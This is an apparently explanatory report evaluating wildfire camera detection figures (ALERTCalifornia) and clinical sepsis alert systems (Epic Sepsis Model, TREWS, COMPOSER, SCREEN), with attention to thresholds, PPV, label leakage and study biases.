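Cal Fire and ALERTCalifornia publish how many fires the system detects and how often it detects them first. The Los Angeles Times covers the pilot, which ran at six command centres. Howard (2025), in *Wildfire Management*, gives ALERTCalifornia's total for 2023. GovTech reports the 2024 figures, and SecurityInfoWatch quotes SeLegue on 2025.

| Period | Fires the system detected | Fires detected before any 911 call |
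|---|---|---|
| First two months of the 2023 pilot | Not given | 77 |
| All of 2023 | Over 1,200 | Not given |
| 2024 | 1,668 | 636 (38%) |
| 2025 | 3,600 | Over 50% |

In the pilot, the system alerted Cal Fire to 128 incidents before any 911 call, and 77 of these (60%) turned out to be fires. The 60% isn't the software's positive predictive value, because it leaves out alerts about fires that callers had already reported. If DigitalPath's engineers were vetting every detection, they would also have kept many false ones from reaching Cal Fire.

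The rise between 2024 and 2025 is hard to interpret because the software may have improved and the number of fires and cameras also changes from year to year. The article with the 2025 figure draws on an announcement by the company that supplies the cameras. In one place the article says that ALERTCalifornia "supported response efforts" for about 3,600 fires, which is a less specific claim than SeLegue's statement that the system alerted Cal Fire to them.

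Only the 2024 figures come with a total for comparison. Cal Fire's area had 7,553 wildfires that year, so the cameras detected 22% of them and were first to detect 8%. Many fires start where no camera can see them, so the 22% doesn't measure the software's sensitivity. Puech, de Moor and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending*, calculated that 49.8% of the 2024 ignitions in their data were within 10 kilometres of an ALERTCalifornia camera and 92.8% within 32 kilometres. They ignored hills and haze, so the share that a camera could see is lower. Their data covered only 817 ignitions, so their percentages can't be combined directly with Cal Fire's.

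The annual counts don't show how many fires were in view of a camera but triggered no alert. They also don't show how many alerts staff rejected, or whether any of those were real. Cal Fire could estimate both by comparing its fire records with the archived images and alerts. Govil and colleagues used the same kind of archive to find smoke images for training.

It is even harder to tell how many of the detected fires would have stayed small anyway. Slumpff thought the fire he was woken for would have reached hundreds of acres by morning. Neal Driscoll, who directs ALERTCalifornia, estimates that a 2023 Kern County fire that crews contained at 52 acres might otherwise have spread to nearly 4,000. Both could be right, but some small fires go out by themselves, and crews would have contained others after a later 911 call. These fires also count as successes if the camera detected them first.

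How early an alert arrives also matters. A meteorologist at Arizona Public Service, a Pano AI customer, says the cameras notify the utility an average of about 45 minutes before the first 911 call. If that average leaves out fires that callers reported first, it overstates the typical gain.

### Independent evidence

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has reviewed wildfire detection technology but hasn't tested the cameras. Howard's testimony for the GAO repeats ALERTCalifornia's count of fires for 2023. According to the testimony, cameras can miss fires hidden behind natural barriers, and researchers are still working to reduce false alerts. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) describes the effectiveness of detection technologies as still under assessment. When the pilot began, Driscoll said the sample was too small to draw conclusions.

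Comparisons with people are scarce. In the test by Dewangan and colleagues, the software classified 83.5% of images correctly, compared with an average of 78.5% for the three people. But the people judged isolated pairs of images in a laboratory, while a lookout in a tower knows the landscape and can watch a suspicious haze for several minutes. Govil wrote in 2021 that his own system would never be better than people actively looking for smoke from fire towers.

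The most informative field trial that Govil and colleagues cite tested two older products, FireWatch and ForestWatch, in Australia. The researchers lit experimental fires, so they knew when each one had started. The median time to detection was 39 minutes for FireWatch and 46 minutes for ForestWatch. Govil and colleagues' system had a median of 13.5 minutes, but they measured from the first visible smoke because they didn't know when the fires had started. They also timed only the fires their system detected.

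## The Epic Sepsis Model and its recommended threshold

Doctors don't agree on what marks the start of sepsis, so anyone counting the cases an alert missed must first decide which cases are sepsis and which alerts came in time.

The dispute over the Epic Sepsis Model shows how much those decisions matter. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, offers the model to hospitals that use its software. Researchers have reported AUROCs for the model's two versions ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.94.

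### When sepsis begins

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's reaction to an infection. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (Malcom) reports that one in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

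No single test shows that a patient has sepsis. Researchers usually identify cases afterwards from the records, by looking for signs of both infection and organ damage. Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions to the same 198,494 visits to a hospital group in the north-eastern United States. They also ran the second version of Epic's model on those visits without showing staff the scores.

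| | Sepsis-3 (research) | SEP-1 (US hospital quality reporting) | Adult Sepsis Event (public health surveillance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Model's AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| PPV at a threshold balancing sensitivity and specificity | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning before onset | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

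The definitions also depend on what clinicians do. Under Sepsis-3, Dutta and colleagues set the time of onset at the first qualifying culture (a laboratory test for infection) or antibiotic. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspects gets neither and so doesn't count as a case. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same limitation in their study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Studies that use such definitions can't show whether an alert would find the patients whom everyone overlooked.

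Even an alert that comes before the official onset of sepsis may be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Most validations would count an alert three hours before onset as a success, but these clinicians would already have been treating the patient for four hours. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case description than when working on a busy ward, so the real gap could be smaller.

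### The model and the threshold of 6

Epic released the first version in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation, the company developed it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model is a logistic regression. It adds up weighted items from the patient's record, such as age, laboratory results and medication, and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 15 to 20 minutes.

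Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8. The operations committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Two county emergency departments in Houston, Texas, also used 6. Doctors and nurses there get a pop-up warning when they open the chart of a patient with a score of 6 or more.

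If the scores were calibrated probabilities, a threshold of 6 would mean alerting when the chance of sepsis reached 6%. That threshold would be right if a miss were about 16 times as bad as a false alarm, and Epic's suggested range would correspond to ratios from about 12 to 19. But researchers at Michigan found that the scores were poorly calibrated, so a hospital that adopted 6 could not tell what ratio it implied.

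### The Michigan study and Epic's reply

In a validation published in June 2021, the Michigan researchers examined 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. They found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations, with a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%.

At that PPV, clinicians would have to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one who developed sepsis at any time during the stay. If they re-evaluated patients at every alert and counted only sepsis within the next four hours, they would have to evaluate 109 to find one case, according to Healthcare Innovation.

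The researchers also checked whether patients had received antibiotics by three hours after onset. The model had flagged 183 patients who had not. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the patients the model missed did get antibiotics in time, which lets us estimate the rest of the table.

| | Flagged by the model | Not flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics in time | 660 | About 1,025 | 39% |
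| No antibiotics in time | 183 | About 684 | 21% |

Clinicians treated about two-thirds of the sepsis patients in time, while the model flagged about one-third. The model was about twice as likely to flag patients who were getting timely treatment anyway as those who most needed an alert. Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen had a similar weakness, since the software tended to detect the arrests that dispatchers also recognised.

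In a statement to TechTarget, Epic argued that the 183 patients showed the model's value, because it is meant to find patients whom clinicians might otherwise miss. That is a fair way to judge an alert, but the model flagged about 38 hospitalisations for each of the 183. By the cost rule, the alerts would be worth sending only if a delay in treating sepsis is at least 37 times as bad as an unhelpful alert. That ratio might be reasonable if a nurse spends two minutes checking the patient, but it would be much harder to justify if every alert led to antibiotics.

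Epic also objected that the researchers chose a threshold that "casts a wide net" and left out the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. But the threshold was within Epic's suggested range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have lowered sensitivity, which was already only 33%.

Epic later made the opposite objection to another study, which compared several scoring systems and found the alerts from Epic's model less timely. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Epic said the researchers had used a threshold several points higher than most of its customers do, and that a lower one would give earlier alerts. Epic was right both times about the direction of the trade-off, but a hospital needs a single threshold at which the model is both early enough and precise enough, and Epic didn't identify one in either reply.

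The more substantial disagreement is over how to define sepsis and its onset. Karandeep Singh, who helped lead the Michigan study, told Malcom that Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and set the time of onset as when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US government agencies. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides had measured different things. But he thought billing codes were too imprecise and that Epic had trained its model to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised.

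### Four ways to count the same alerts

Even with a fixed definition of sepsis, researchers have to decide how close to onset an alert must be to count as a detection. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to the two Houston emergency departments in 2023. The model raised an alert in 7,183 of them, and 5,433 patients had sepsis. The published counts yield at least four different figures for the model's sensitivity.

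| What counts as a detection | Cases detected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| An alert at any time during the visit or hospital stay | 2,253 of 5,433 | 41.5% |
| An alert before onset | About 1,127 of 5,433 | 21% |
| An alert in the six hours before onset | 550 of 5,433 | 10.1% |
| The same, leaving out patients whose alert came at another time | 550 of 3,730 | 14.7% |

Ostermayer and colleagues report the first and last of these. The last is higher than the third only because its denominator excludes 1,703 sepsis patients whose alert came too early or too late. Those patients are misses under the six-hour rule, so 10.1% is the more consistent figure. The PPV also falls, from 31% when sepsis at any time counts to 8% with the six-hour window.

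In half of the 2,253 cases with an alert, the alert came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero. According to the paper, the other half of the alerts came within six hours before onset. That is hard to reconcile with the count of 550, so the second row of the table is less certain than the others.

The right way to count alerts depends on what the hospital wants them to do. If an alert is meant to put a patient on a watch list, one that comes ten hours before onset may be useful, and the six-hour rule is too strict. If an alert is meant to speed up the first dose of antibiotics, one that comes after onset helps only when nobody has started treatment.

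The Houston alerts were live during the study, which could have made the model look better than it was. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are both part of the definition of sepsis the researchers used. Some borderline patients may therefore have counted as sepsis cases partly because of the alert.

### Scores that follow the clinicians

An alert can also come before the official onset of sepsis without giving clinicians new information. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics. The model uses that order as input, so the score rises at the next update and the doctor gets an alert about a patient they have already started to treat. Researchers call this label leakage because the model's inputs contain information about the outcome it is meant to predict.

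Kamran and colleagues tested how much this affected the first version, using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that can show poor oxygen supply to the tissues) before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The researchers calculated the model's performance three times, using fewer of its scores each time.

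| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity at a threshold of 6 | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the first of those orders as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the PPV is about the same as the base rate, so an alert at that stage was no more informative than picking patients at random.

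Besides leakage, the drop could also reflect the smaller amount of information in the record early in a stay. The median patient with sepsis had 22 orders on file when clinicians first acted, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Leakage from orders can't explain that 0.09 drop, so it may explain only part of the 0.15 drop in Epic's model. The rest probably reflects the difficulty of predicting sepsis so early.

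The result also depends on treating a lactate test or blood culture as proof that the clinician has recognised sepsis. But clinicians order these tests when they are unsure, so an alert might still persuade them to start antibiotics sooner. When Kamran and colleagues counted only antibiotics and fluids as a response, the AUROC before the first order was 0.55, which is still poor but slightly better than chance.

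### How results vary between hospitals

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the model's first version, covering more than 900,000 hospitalisations. The average AUROC was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. In one of the studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

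Two studies at the University of Michigan, covering overlapping years, found PPVs of 12% and 8% at a threshold of 6. Patel and colleagues cite these results as an example of one threshold performing differently at different sites, but the site was the same. The difference must come from the period, the selection of patients or the definition of sepsis, so a hospital may not be able to predict its PPV even from its own validation.

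A fixed threshold can also create a different workload for staff when the mix of patients changes. Piatek reported in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that sepsis alerts jumped at the hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, even though they had fewer patients. COVID-19 can cause many of the same abnormal measurements as sepsis.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that combines many small decision trees and that hospitals can retrain on their own records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the first version. When the meta-analysis appeared, Epic told TechTarget that most of the studies in it were about its first-generation models.

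Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had retrained it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version in the same patients. To compare the systems, they found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| Health system | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | PPV | Sepsis cases excluded | Sensitivity if the excluded cases count as misses |
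|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 30.1% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 15.4% | 51% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 9.8% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 20.0% | 48% |

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic suggested a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation of the new version. That threshold would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three. Epic expects hospitals to adjust the threshold after testing the model locally, and Patel and colleagues advise running the model silently before anyone sees an alert.

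The last two columns concern patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available. Epic considers the new version's scores unreliable at that stage, so Wong and colleagues left these patients out. The last column adds them back as misses, which lowers sensitivity considerably. The clinical loss is probably smaller than one would expect from the lower sensitivity, because these patients had already had a culture or antibiotics, so someone suspected an infection.

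The new version seems to depend much less on clinicians' actions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. In the cases the model caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders. But the alerts were live, so clinicians may have placed some of the orders in response to them.

Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by running the model silently. They also repeated Kamran and colleagues' test and found that the AUROC under Sepsis-3 did not drop when they used only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order. This was almost inevitable, because Sepsis-3 onset already depends on the first culture or antibiotic, so there were few later scores to remove. Their overall AUROC of 0.89 therefore already describes the model's performance before those steps. It fell to 0.75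 when they used only scores from before the first order for lactate, the most common first step in Kamran and colleagues' study.

Another limitation of the AUROC of 0.89 is that about two-thirds of the visits were by people whom the emergency department sent home. Very few of them had sepsis, and a model can easily give most of them low scores. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who are harder to tell apart, the AUROC was 0.75.

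Dutta and colleagues found that the PPV never exceeded 50%, even at high thresholds that few patients reached. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases but flagged 21% of all visits. It had a positive net benefit only for hospitals that consider a false alarm much less harmful than a miss.

Wong and colleagues say, based on other published studies, that the new version outperforms older rule-based scores such as the systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS) criteria, which check for abnormal temperature, heart rate, breathing and white blood cell counts. They didn't test the older scores on their own patients. They also note that the reported results for several other AI sepsis models are better than those for Epic's.

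### Counting patients or counting alerts

Most of these figures count patients rather than alerts. Tuttle and colleagues compared the two ways of counting across 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. They used the second version of the model with a threshold of 25 and did not retrain it. Staff did not see the scores.

To count by patient, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for each patient with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alarms for every true alert. To count by prediction, they checked every hour whether a patient's recent scores had reached 25, and whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or 24 false alarms for every true alert.

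The count by patient looks better partly because it leaves out many errors. If a patient's score reaches 25 on Monday and sepsis begins on Thursday, the count by patient omits the Monday alert, while the count by prediction includes it as a false alarm. Some clinicians might consider that alert a useful early warning.

A hospital can count patients to estimate how many would go on a watch list, and count alerts to estimate how many interruptions staff would face. Wong and colleagues also found more false alarms when they counted by prediction. Clinicians would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours, compared with 4 to 8 if sepsis at any later point in the stay counted.

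Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce interruptions. Tuttle and colleagues simulated this by blocking further alerts for eight hours after each one, and the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, blocked alerts closer to onset. Muting may therefore reduce alert fatigue but cause more misses. The simulation probably overstates the harm, because a clinician who received the first alert might already be watching the patient more closely. A hospital could let a new alert through if the score rises well above its earlier level.

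### An alert that calls a huddle

*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes two children's emergency departments where an alert interrupts the nurse and prompts the team to hold a "sepsis huddle", a short discussion to screen the patient before any treatment.

After these departments introduced the alert, only 1,114 of 331,061 visits (0.34%) involved sepsis. At that rate, a system with the sensitivity and specificity of setting A in the invented system would produce alerts that are true about 9% of the time.

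The researchers found that the model predicted sepsis less well than its supplier had reported, but treatment still became somewhat faster. Children with sepsis received their first dose of fluids an average of 16.7 minutes sooner than before the alert was introduced. The average time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The study compared two periods without randomly assigning the alert, so other improvements in care could account for some of the change. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6% to 4% of sepsis cases, but the difference was not statistically significant.

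## Sepsis alerts judged by what happened to patients

Most research on sepsis alerts only tests a model on past records. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 studies of machine learning alerts in emergency departments and found only three that measured clinical outcomes. Evaluations of a few systems now cover what clinicians did after an alert and how many patients died, but only some assigned the alert at random.

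### TREWS and the clinicians who answer it

Johns Hopkins University developed TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from vital signs, laboratory results, notes and medical history. It doesn't use antibiotic orders, so it avoids one source of the leakage that affected Epic's model. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) describes its use at five hospitals in and around Maryland and Washington, D.C., between 2018 and 2020.

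Before each hospital switched the system on, the team ran the model on that hospital's past records and chose the threshold that caught 80% of sepsis cases, which limited misses to 20% in those records. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, which reports interviews with users, the version at one hospital also waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before sending an alert, because clinicians had asked for that. Waiting makes an alert more likely to be correct but delays it.

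A TREWS alert is an icon in the clinician's patient list, not a pop-up. A doctor or advanced practice provider (such as a nurse practitioner) can open it, read the reasons for the alert and record whether they think the patient has sepsis now. Although answering is optional, clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89% of alerts, and for 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the patients they evaluated.

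Henry and colleagues also identified sepsis cases from the records afterwards. Their counts show how the software and the clinicians performed as two detectors in series.

| | Visits with sepsis | Visits without sepsis | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All visits screened | 9,805 | 459,614 | 2.1% |
| TREWS sent an alert | 8,033 | 23,558 | 25% |
| A clinician confirmed the alert | 5,388 | 5,256 | 51% |

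The software caught 82% of sepsis cases and missed 1,772. Clinicians did not confirm another 2,645 that it had caught, which left only 55% of all cases both caught and confirmed. Some of the patients with unconfirmed alerts still got prompt treatment, because clinicians could treat sepsis without recording an evaluation, or dismiss an alert and change their minds later.

About half of the confirmed alerts were for patients who did not later meet the criteria for sepsis. Some of these patients may have had an infection that early treatment stopped before it damaged any organs. Other alerts may have been confirmed because of automation bias, but the counts can't be used to tell these cases apart.

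Clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly if their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours, which fits the research on alert fatigue. However, those who had recently used the tool were 22% more likely to do so. A threshold that produces very few alerts could therefore also make prompt evaluation less likely, by leaving clinicians unfamiliar with the tool.

### Did prompt confirmation save lives?

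*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) examined deaths at the same five hospitals. According to a 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, TREWS monitored 590,736 patients, and the analysis covers the 6,877 with sepsis whose alert came before their first antibiotics. Adjusted for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of 18.7%) when a clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody had.

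Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without TREWS. Clinicians would have recognised sepsis in many of these patients anyway. It compares patients whose clinician quickly agreed with the alert with patients whose clinician disagreed, responded late or didn't respond, and the two groups may differ in other ways that affect survival.

Henry and colleagues found several such differences. Clinicians more often dismissed correct alerts when the patient lacked typical symptoms of sepsis, when the patient was severely ill in other ways, or when the alert came in the evening or at night. Severely ill patients are more likely to die whatever the clinician does, which would make prompt confirmation look more protective than it is. Clinicians also dismissed more alerts about younger patients, who are more likely to survive, and this would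 make prompt confirmation look less protective than it is.

The adjustment accounts only for what the records contain. Suppose some patients have an unrecorded complication that raises their risk of death from 10% to 40%. If 20% of the promptly confirmed patients and 31% of the others had it, mortality would differ by 3.3 percentage points even if confirmation had no effect. Clinicians who answer alerts quickly may also give better care in general.

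The most obvious way confirmation could save lives is by speeding up treatment. Among sepsis patients, Henry and colleagues found that the median time from alert to antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter after a prompt confirmation. But a doctor who confirms sepsis will order antibiotics sooner than one who has concluded that the patient doesn't have it, so part of this gap reflects the doctor's opinion rather than the alert. Prompt evaluation, whether or not the doctor confirmed sepsis, was associated with a smaller gap of 1.12 hours.

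Even the larger gap seems too small to explain the difference in deaths. Dutta and colleagues cite an estimate that each hour of delay raises mortality by 4%. At that rate, ordering antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner would reduce deaths by about 7%, much less than 18.7%. Other parts of sepsis care and unmeasured differences between the patients could account for the rest. Al-Juhani and colleagues rated the study's analysis at high risk of bias. Henry, the senior researcher Suchi Saria and Johns Hopkins are also entitled to revenue from Bayesian Health, which licenses the technology.

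### COMPOSER and the predictions it withholds

COMPOSER, a neural network built at the University of California San Diego (UCSD), estimates every hour whether an emergency patient will develop sepsis within the next four hours. Before it gives a score, it checks whether the patient's data resemble the cases it was trained on. If they don't, because of a typing error, missing results or an unusual illness, it labels the case "indeterminate" and sends no alert. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes the method, which filters out unfamiliar cases using conformal prediction, the family of methods that Sandireddy used to set thresholds for smoke detectors.

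The developers have reported that this reduces false alarms by 75%. However, patients who have sepsis and unusual data also get no alert. The hospital should count these indeterminate cases as misses when it calculates sensitivity.

In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) report what happened when two UCSD emergency departments began using COMPOSER in December 2022. The team set the threshold at 80% sensitivity. Earlier tests at that threshold had found a PPV of 20.1%. Doctors first reviewed the alerts in a silent trial. Once the system was live, an alert appeared when a nurse opened the patient's chart. It listed the main reasons for the score, and the nurse could answer that no infection was likely, that treatment was already under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately.

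Each nurse received an average of only 1.65 alerts a month. Nurses left about 6% of alerts unanswered and chose to notify a doctor for about 55%. Both shares stayed steady over the five-month study.

The researchers compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 23 months before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it.

| | Before | Expected after the launch without COMPOSER | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
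| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the complete set of recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Timely antibiotics | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |

The headline result, a fall in mortality of 1.9 percentage points, or 22 lives saved, compares the actual rate with a forecast that a statistical model made from earlier trends, the season and the mix of patients. The before-and-after difference is only 0.8 points, which would not be statistically significant. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen. A rise was plausible because sepsis is deadlier in winter, but the model's data covered only two earlier winters, both during the COVID-19 pandemic.

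The number of alerts is also low for an effect of this size. At 235 a month, about 1,120 alerts appeared during the study. If 20% of them were true, about 225 concerned patients with sepsis. At the expected death rate, only about 26 of those patients would have died, so the alerts would have had to save nearly all 26. The PPV may have been much higher in live use, or the patients who triggered alerts may have been sicker than average. Boussina and colleagues suggest that the launch may have made staff more aware of sepsis, and that this could have helped patients who never triggered an alert.

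The alert could also have changed who counted as a sepsis patient, since the study's definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics. The departments recorded about 7.2 sepsis cases a day before the launch and 7.9 after it. Over the five months, that made 110 more cases than at the earlier rate. If those were mild cases that staff would previously have treated less aggressively, and 2% of those patients died, the overall death rate would have fallen from 10.3% to 9.5% even if the alert saved no one. However, the average severity of illness was the same in both periods, which counts against this explanation. The extra cases may instead have come from more sepsis in winter.

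Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, the one that serves many patients with little access to other care. The study had no comparison hospital without the alert. Boussina and colleagues also found that patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse chose to notify a doctor, but nurses would naturally do so for the patients who looked most clearly septic. The same problem affects the results for confirmed alerts in TREWS.

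### The SCREEN trial

Studies that don't assign the alert at random tend to report larger benefits. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) combined 36 studies of sepsis alerts. In the 30 without randomisation, patients were 31% less likely to die with an alert than with usual care. In the six randomised trials, the reduction was 15%, with a confidence interval from 39% fewer deaths to 17% more. The paper also gives a combined estimate of 29%, but this uses the non-randomised results as the starting assumption for the trials.

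Two reports from 2026 describe improvements that may have had causes other than the alert or AI model. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports a 14% relative reduction in deaths among patients flagged by an alert in London hospitals, but doesn't describe any random assignment. *Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* found that the share of sepsis patients admitted to intensive care fell from 34.4% to 30.4% after a hospital introduced an AI model. It compared 2011–2019 with 2019–2024, and much else about sepsis care could have changed over that time.

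The six trials that Zhang and colleagues combined included fewer than 3,000 patients. The SCREEN trial, which Arabi and colleagues published in 2025, was about 20 times as large, with 60,055 admissions to wards in five Saudi hospitals. Its alert used a checklist called qSOFA rather than machine learning. The three signs on the checklist are fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state, and any patient who showed two of them within 12 hours triggered an alert.

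According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the system notified the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and both the bedside nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge the alert. NEJM Journal Watch adds that the hospitals trained clinicians in how to respond. The same software ran on every ward from the start, but staff on different wards began seeing its alerts at different times, in a random order (a stepped-wedge design).

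According to a review by Critical Care Reviews, 3.2% of patients on wards with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% on wards with hidden alerts. But after statistical adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). This would mean one death prevented for every 206 patients screened.

The adjustment matters so much because every ward started with hidden alerts, so the patients with visible alerts came later on average. They were also sicker. Almost 12% had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5% of the patients with hidden alerts, and more had weakened immune systems. According to the statistical model, about 3.7% of the patients with visible alerts would have died without the alerts.

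The researchers had published their *Statistical analysis plan* in advance, so they could not have chosen the adjustment to suit the result. But the benefit, as with COMPOSER, appears only in comparison with an estimate of what later patients' death rate would have been without the alerts, and a pandemic makes that unusually hard to estimate. SCREEN is still stronger evidence than the TREWS or COMPOSER studies because the researchers randomized the order in which wards started using the alerts.

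Staff did respond to the alerts. Doctors acknowledged them for 72% of the patients who triggered one, and care changed in the expected direction.

| Among patients who triggered an alert | Alert visible (4,299) | Alert hidden (5,394) |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate test within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| Blood culture during the ward stay | 60.3% | 49.9% |
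| New antibiotics during the ward stay | 80.8% | 72.2% |

Most patients received antibiotics whether or not staff saw an alert, and few received fluids quickly in either group. *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality*, a summary on HealthManagement.org, suggests that better communication between nurses and doctors after an alert may also have helped.

### Trials of faster treatment

SCREEN's planners calculated that they would need about 65,000 patients to detect a plausible effect on mortality. Smaller trials usually measure how quickly patients are treated instead. For example, the main outcome in *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department*, a trial in four children's emergency departments, was whether children received antibiotics and fluid within an hour of suspected sepsis.

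In Thailand, Kijpaisalratana and colleagues ran a cluster-randomised trial (one that assigns groups, not individual patients) of a machine learning alert in the emergency department of a teaching hospital. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports results for 574 patients with sepsis. With the alert, 68.4% received antibiotics within an hour of triage, compared with 60.1% without it. Within three hours, the figures were 94.5% and 89.0%.

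Both differences were statistically significant, but the first only narrowly. By a simple test, it would have lost significance if two fewer patients in the alert group had received antibiotics within the hour. The median time to antibiotics fell from 50 minutes to 46. The department already gave antibiotics quickly, so the alert could improve little. The same was true in Copenhagen, where dispatchers recognised most cardiac arrests without an alert.

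Epic's model was also tested in a trial at a US hospital where care was much slower to begin with. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that researchers randomly assigned emergency patients in 2019 to have their alerts shown or silenced. The alert also notified a pharmacist. Among the 598 patients with sepsis, the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours when alerts were shown and 3.0 hours when they were silenced. Over the following four weeks, patients whose alerts were shown spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the others.

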